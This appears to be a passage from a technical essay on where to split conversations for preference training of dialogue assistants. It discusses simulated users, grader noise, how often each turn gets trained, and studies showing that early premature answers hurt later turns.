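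The 484 replies used here could instead produce about 74 pairs with random branch points, since a four-turn conversation plus one random replay takes 6.5 replies on average. About 18 of those pairs would split at turn 2, and 9 of the 18 would compare asking with assuming, or about 3 if the assistant asks only 10% of the time. Estimation yields a much more reliable label for one history, while random branching covers more users and requests but includes over 50 pairs that compare little more than wording. For a short booking, estimation is not obviously the better use of computing. It makes more sense if a reading that takes little computing, like the answer probe, first narrows down the turns.

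### Success with a simulated user

Besides having no user, mathematics has the advantage that answers are easy to check with almost no error. A grader that mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures shrinks every real change by a fifth, so the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 at turn 2 looks like 0.24. With 20% errors it looks like 0.18, which is below the threshold. A booking is easier to grade than most dialogues because a program can compare the ticket with the date given to the simulated user, whereas a coaching session or an open-ended chat has no answer key.

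The simulated user's own variation also adds to the noise. *Hear2Act* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, controls it with fixed rules. For example, the simulated user reveals a preference about overnight travel if the assistant asks about it. The team can then attribute differences in outcome to the assistant. Fixing the user causes a problem when choosing branch points, however. If every rollout uses the same simulated user, who happens to want to travel tomorrow, the assumption at turn 2 succeeds almost every time and the estimates don't reveal that it was a mistake. The pipeline therefore has to vary the user's hidden wishes across rollouts, at least among those that fit what the user has said so far, which brings back some of the noise.

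The answer probe would need adjusting as well. Suppose the pipeline appends "The travel date is" to the transcript, and before turn 2 the model gives tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and Friday 0.1. If the assistant assumes tomorrow and that probability rises to 0.99, the Jensen–Shannon score is 0.02. If the assistant asks and the user answers "Friday", the model switches to Friday and the score is about 0.50. So the probe would identify turn 2 only if the assistant asked.

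*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling upset users, gets a signal for each turn without extra rollouts. Its simulator updates the user's emotional state after every reply, and the change serves as the turn's reward. *EIBench* uses these rewards for reinforcement learning, not to choose branch points, but a large change could mark a candidate. However, the reward measures immediate improvement, so it can miss a choice that pleases the user now but causes trouble later, such as picking the 8:04.

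*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes DIVERT, a method for testing agents that reuses the shared opening of simulated conversations and tries different user messages at decisive points. According to the paper, greetings and identity checks rarely affect later decisions, so generating them again is wasteful. DIVERT uses a language model to pick the decisive points and does not estimate how much each one changes the chance of success.

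Among the dialogue methods already discussed, *Preference Tree Optimization* comes closest to branching where the chance of success changes, because it keeps a turn only if the scores of the best and worst replies differ enough. With a higher threshold and rollouts to the end of the conversation, it would select turns by their effect on the outcome. It compares replies with each other instead of with the model's average, so a rare question about the date would show the full 0.6 difference, as long as at least one candidate asked it.

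## How much training the opening turns receive

The rule for picking the branch point also determines how often training reaches each turn. If the loss covers only the reply at the branch point, the pairs that split at turn $t$ are the only ones that train turn $t$. If the loss covers the whole continuation, pairs that split earlier train it too. With $p_s$ as the share of pairs that split at turn $s$, the share of pairs that train turn $t$ is

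$$p_t\ \text{ for the branch turn alone},\qquad \sum_{s\le t}p_s\ \text{ for the whole continuation}$$

This count includes only the pairs whose loss contains the turn's own tokens. Training also changes other turns through the shared weights, but it gives no signal about whether those changes are improvements.

The table gives the shares in percent for conversations with up to five assistant turns.

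| Where the pairs split | Text in the loss | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, five-turn conversations | Branch turn | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Evenly, five-turn conversations | Whole continuation | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| REFUEL's draw, one to five turns | Branch turn | 45.7 | 25.7 | 15.7 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| REFUEL's draw, one to five turns | Whole continuation | 45.7 | 51.3 | 47.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
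| Last turn, five-turn conversations | Branch turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Last turn, one to five turns | Branch turn | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

REFUEL uses the third row. It draws a length from 1 to 5 and then a turn within that length, so the first turn's share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or 45.7%, and the fifth turn's is 1/25, or 4%. Part of this gap arises because every conversation has a first turn but only one in five has a fifth. Among conversations long enough to contain a given turn, the chance of training it falls from 46% for the first turn to 20% for the fifth.

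In the last row, the 20% for turn 1 comes entirely from one-turn conversations, so an opening that has to prepare for later turns gets no training. Last-turn training still matches or beats REFUEL's win rate at turn 1, but the judge there apparently sees only the opening, so that win rate doesn't measure how well the opening prepares for later turns.

When the loss covers whole continuations and all conversations are equally long, no choice of branch points can train the opening more often than a later turn, because any pair that trains turn 1 also trains every turn after it. All turns are trained equally often only if every pair branches at turn 1.

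Training strength also differs, because the same factor scales the training on every turn after a split. Once the later turns alone produce a margin of 2, the opening turns receive about a quarter of the initial training strength, even if the model hasn't yet learned anything about them.

### Where GPT-4o found the mistakes

Ma and colleagues report where GPT-4o located the mistakes in the failed social dialogues used for SDPO. The positions they report are all odd, probably because their index counts both speakers' messages. In their prompt format, message 0 contains the background text, plus the other party's opening line if that party speaks first. The agent's replies are then messages 1, 3, and so on.

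The last column of the table assumes that every trained segment covers two of the agent's turns, which is true of 89% of them.

| Agent's turn | Index | Mistakes located | Share (%) | Pairs that train this turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 358 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 | 580 | 48 | 78 |
| 3 | 5 | 104 | 9 | 57 |
| 4 or later | 7 or higher | 160 | 13 | 22 at most, for turn 4 |

The counts add up to 1,202, and the published percentages use that total, but the finished dataset has only 1,019 pairs. Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference. The likely reason for the missing 183 is that the pipeline drops a conversation if none of its five replays scores better. If so, the table describes the conversations GPT-4o read rather than the pairs that trained the agent. Depending on which turns the dropped cases came from, between 17% and 35% of the finished pairs split at the agent's first turn.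 A share of 30% or slightly more seems most likely, since a replay from an early turn has more room to improve on the original.

GPT-4o put 78% of the mistakes in the agent's first two turns. The published segment lengths and the amount of text cut off after them imply that these conversations averaged more than four agent turns, so about half of the mistakes would have fallen there if they were spread evenly. Early turns may matter more in a negotiation, but the result could also come from the loose instructions given to GPT-4o, which fit almost any early turn.

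Even with this skew toward early turns, the agent's first turn gets less than half as much training as its second. Segments start at the mistake and run forward, so the second turn gets training from segments that start at either turn.

### Problems with a thinly trained opening

When branch points are split evenly across turns and training covers whole continuations, the opening turn gets a fifth as many pairs as the last turn. Those pairs also have the noisiest labels in the dataset, because each label depends on every reply and user message that follows the opening.

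If training does change the opening, it also makes the pairs that branch later out of date. With even splits in five-turn conversations, 80% of the pairs have turn 1 in their shared prefix. Suppose the assistant used to ask only for the stations at turn 1, and after training it also asks for the date in 60% of conversations. The histories in those pairs now occur in only 40% of conversations. The pairs are still correct, since an assistant that forgets to ask for the date at turn 1 should ask at turn 2, but the data contain no examples of how to continue after the better opening. Collecting fresh conversations would fix this, although REFUEL's second round of fresh data added little.

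The opening can also get worse without any pair that trains it. Ma and colleagues found that every preference-training method they tried made the agent's replies longer, a common side effect of DPO. The extra words seemed useful in their negotiations, but long replies were usually a bad sign in the experiments of Laban and colleagues, where a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. They ran ten conversations for each model and instruction and sorted them by the length of the assistant's replies. On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50% higher than those with the longest. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contain more assumptions. If DPO on later turns also lengthens the opening, a pair that splits after turn 1 does not correct it.

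A rule that finds mistakes late causes a different problem, because training makes the consequences milder but leaves the habit that causes them. After training on a split at turn 4 of the ticket example, the assistant reads dates back but still guesses them, so the user has to correct it just before paying, after choosing a train and a seat on the wrong day.

Morosini and colleagues trace a late failure back to an early misreading by considering what else the user could have wanted. Suppose a booking can be on any of 7 days, at 3 times of day, with 2 kinds of seat. The assistant has recorded "morning", "tomorrow" and "window", and the user rejects the ticket. If exactly one entry is wrong, the user could want 2 other bookings that differ only in the time, 6 that differ only in the day and 1 that differs only in the seat. Morosini and colleagues prove that if all bookings were equally likely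 beforehand and all entries equally reliable, the probability that an entry is wrong is proportional to its count. The date is therefore wrong with probability 6/9, or 67%.

The calculation doesn't use the time at which the failure came to light, so it has no built-in preference for late turns. In controlled tests with the highest rate of planted errors, the full method's top-ranked entry was actually wrong in 74.4% of failed conversations, against 62.8% for the best alternative. Morosini and colleagues use the probabilities to repair a conversation while it is running. Depending on the method's confidence, it leaves an entry alone, asks the user to confirm it or deletes it. In free-form conversations across four domains, this reduced the number of extra exchanges after a first failure by 46 to 79% compared with the best alternative. The same probabilities could be used to pick a branch point,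 though calculating them requires a complete list of possible requests.

### Evidence that early replies do damage

In Laban and colleagues' simulated conversations, models scored much lower when they tried to answer early. The table groups the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer and gives the average score out of 100 across fifteen models.

| First full attempt | Average score |
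|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

An early attempt leaves more chances to try again, because the conversation continues until the model gets the answer right or the user has nothing left to reveal. Early answerers still scored less than half as much as late ones. Every model scored higher in the last group than in the first, but some didn't improve steadily. For example, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 66.4 in the fourth group to 50.2 in the last.

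The comparison covers only programming and maths, because on the other four tasks models usually attempted an answer at the first turn. It also doesn't hold the problem fixed, so the groups may differ in difficulty.

Another experiment by Laban and colleagues is stronger evidence that the earlier conversation itself lowers scores. After the user had revealed the task piece by piece, a final message repeated all of it. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same information as a single list without the earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 and 84.4. Both models had the complete task in both cases, so the earlier conversation appears to account for the difference of 14 to 18 points. That conversation included the models' own early attempts. Laban and colleagues found that later attempts tended to grow longer as models built on earlier ones, and even the correct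 programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of the assistant's replies directly on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations like Laban and colleagues', kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate its final reply. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain doesn't seem to come from the shorter text. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply raised the score by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for using the word once.

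*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a similar result on maths problems, where removing the model's past replies recovered part of the lost performance.

An average gain of 0.027 is small, so most early replies can't be doing much harm. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly even though the model did well when given the complete instruction. In 63.7% of these, at least one of the replacements improved the result. On pass-or-fail tasks, replacing a single reply turned failure into success in 48.4% of 157 conversations. On average, 57.6% of the replies tested in a conversation made no difference to the final score when replaced.

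Chance probably accounts for some of these successes. A conversation that failed a pass-or-fail task can't get worse, so any change in outcome counts as an improvement, and Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation. If each new attempt had a 10% chance of success regardless of the edit, six attempts would have a 47% chance of producing at least one success. Li and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, the least random setting, but Laban and colleagues found that results still varied a good deal at that temperature. The share of replies that made no difference is more useful for choosing branch points, since it suggests that a random split will often fall on a turn that doesn't matter.

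These studies test whether earlier replies harm later ones. They give less support to the narrower claim that a mistake at the first turn does more harm than one at the third. The closest evidence for that claim comes from Laban and colleagues, who grouped conversations by when the model first attempted an answer.

The damage also depends on the task. Laban and colleagues found no drop when the user supplied a document for translation two sentences at a time, presumably because the model could translate each part without the rest. Newer models still have this problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests question answering with retrieved documents. GPT-5.6 Luna was the best model, but it lost an average of 5.4 points of F1 when the question arrived in pieces. The drop was significant in 28 of 35 combinations of dataset and retrieval method.

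### Ways to train the opening

Training the opening directly has worked, though the best-tested method isn't DPO. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first fine-tune a model on maths problems that a user reveals in pieces. While information is missing, the target reply says the model needs more information or asks for a specific missing detail. At the last turn, the target is one of the model's own correct answers to the complete problem. This stage trains every turn, but afterwards the model too often holds back when it could answer.

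A second stage corrects this by training only the last turn, so the earlier replies get no gradient. The model answers the same problem twice, once from a single complete message and once at the end of a conversation containing its own current replies. Training then moves the token probabilities of the second answer toward those of the first. With both stages, five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100% of their original single-turn accuracy on maths, closing 75 to 100% of the gap.

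The benchmark makes waiting a safe strategy because the simulated user keeps revealing details even if the assistant doesn't ask. A user who picks the 8:04 without noticing the date won't volunteer more details. An assistant that learned to say "tell me more" would do well on the benchmark but could still sell the wrong ticket.

Two reinforcement-learning methods also try to reduce premature answers. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) simulates an entire conversation at each training step and rewards the model for answering correctly and for holding back when it can't yet answer. *ICPO* (2026) adds incomplete requests to the training data and makes the reward depend on the kind of request. It reports that multi-turn results improved by 75% on average and that single-turn results were preserved.

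For preference pairs, the simplest remedy is to add more that branch at the opening. Zhang and colleagues got a modest gain from training on clarifying questions, which suggests that such pairs can help, but their conversations ended soon after the question.

Opening pairs take more compute when conversations are long. In a five-turn conversation, comparing two candidate openings takes 42 model replies with five rollouts per opening, compared with 10 replies with one rollout per opening.

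If the opening pairs all come from bookings that failed because the assistant assumed a date, the chosen reply always asks for the date, and the assistant may learn to ask users who have already given one. The dataset also needs openings where the request is complete and the better reply checks the timetable without asking. *ICPO* deals with the same problem by making its reward depend on the request.

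Another remedy is to balance the sampling by turn. If only the branch turn is in the loss, this is easy: the pipeline can draw the turn first and then a conversation long enough to contain it. If the loss covers whole continuations, extra pairs at the opening also train every later turn, so a further change is needed, such as trimming the continuations. For example, if each pair trains only two turns and the splits are spread evenly across five-turn conversations, 20% of pairs train the first turn and 40% train each of the others. Doubling the number of pairs that split at turn 1 changes the shares for turns 1 to 5 to 33, 50, 33, 33 and 33%.

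A second option is to keep whole continuations and divide the log-ratio of turn $t$ by $t$, which gives each turn the same total weight under even splits. Shared turns still cancel because their weights are the same in both versions. But the weights change what the loss optimizes, and nobody seems to have tested them for this purpose.

Long and colleagues come closest to balanced sampling in dialogue DPO. They describe drawing the branch point from a range of turns, but they don't compare this experimentally with any other way of choosing it.

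Developers could also mix whole-conversation pairs with branched ones. If a quarter of the pairs are whole conversations and the rest split evenly across five turns, the shares of pairs that train each turn become 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100%. When both members of a whole-conversation pair start with the same request and the same simulated user, the pair is equivalent to a split at turn 1, and its label is just as noisy. Whole-conversation pairs from existing logs take less computing, but the users in them may have wanted different things from the start. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tried a mixture.

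### A comparison that seems to be missing

No study seems to have compared dialogue models trained with DPO on the same conversations split at the judged mistake, at a random turn and at the most uncertain turn. In the SDPO experiments, Ma and colleagues varied which text after the split went into the loss, but they never chose the branch turn at random, so their results don't show how much GPT-4o's choice of turn contributed.

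The closest tests differ in training method or in what they select. Chen and colleagues compared random branching with branching by entropy and by disagreement with a teacher, but they used distillation on household tasks and maths. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses DPO, but selects which pairs of replies to label instead of where to split a conversation. It found that, under the same labeling budget, random selection was hard to beat with an uncertainty-based method that favors pairs with a large predicted difference in reward.

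A fair comparison would give every rule the same failed conversations, the same number of replays from each branch point and the same amount of text in the loss. It would also separate the judge's skill from the positions it prefers. GPT-4o placed 78% of SDPO's mistakes in the first two turns, so it might beat a random rule only because its choices train early turns more often. Comparing it with a random rule that splits conversations at each turn as often as GPT-4o does (30% at turn 1, 48% at turn 2 and so on), but without reading them, would show whether reading the conversation helps.

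With success rates near 50%, the test would need about 5,000 conversations per rule for a 2-point difference between two rules to reach two standard errors. That is ten times as many as the 500 prompts in REFUEL's evaluation. The test would also need several training runs per rule, since runs of the same rule can differ by a point or two.
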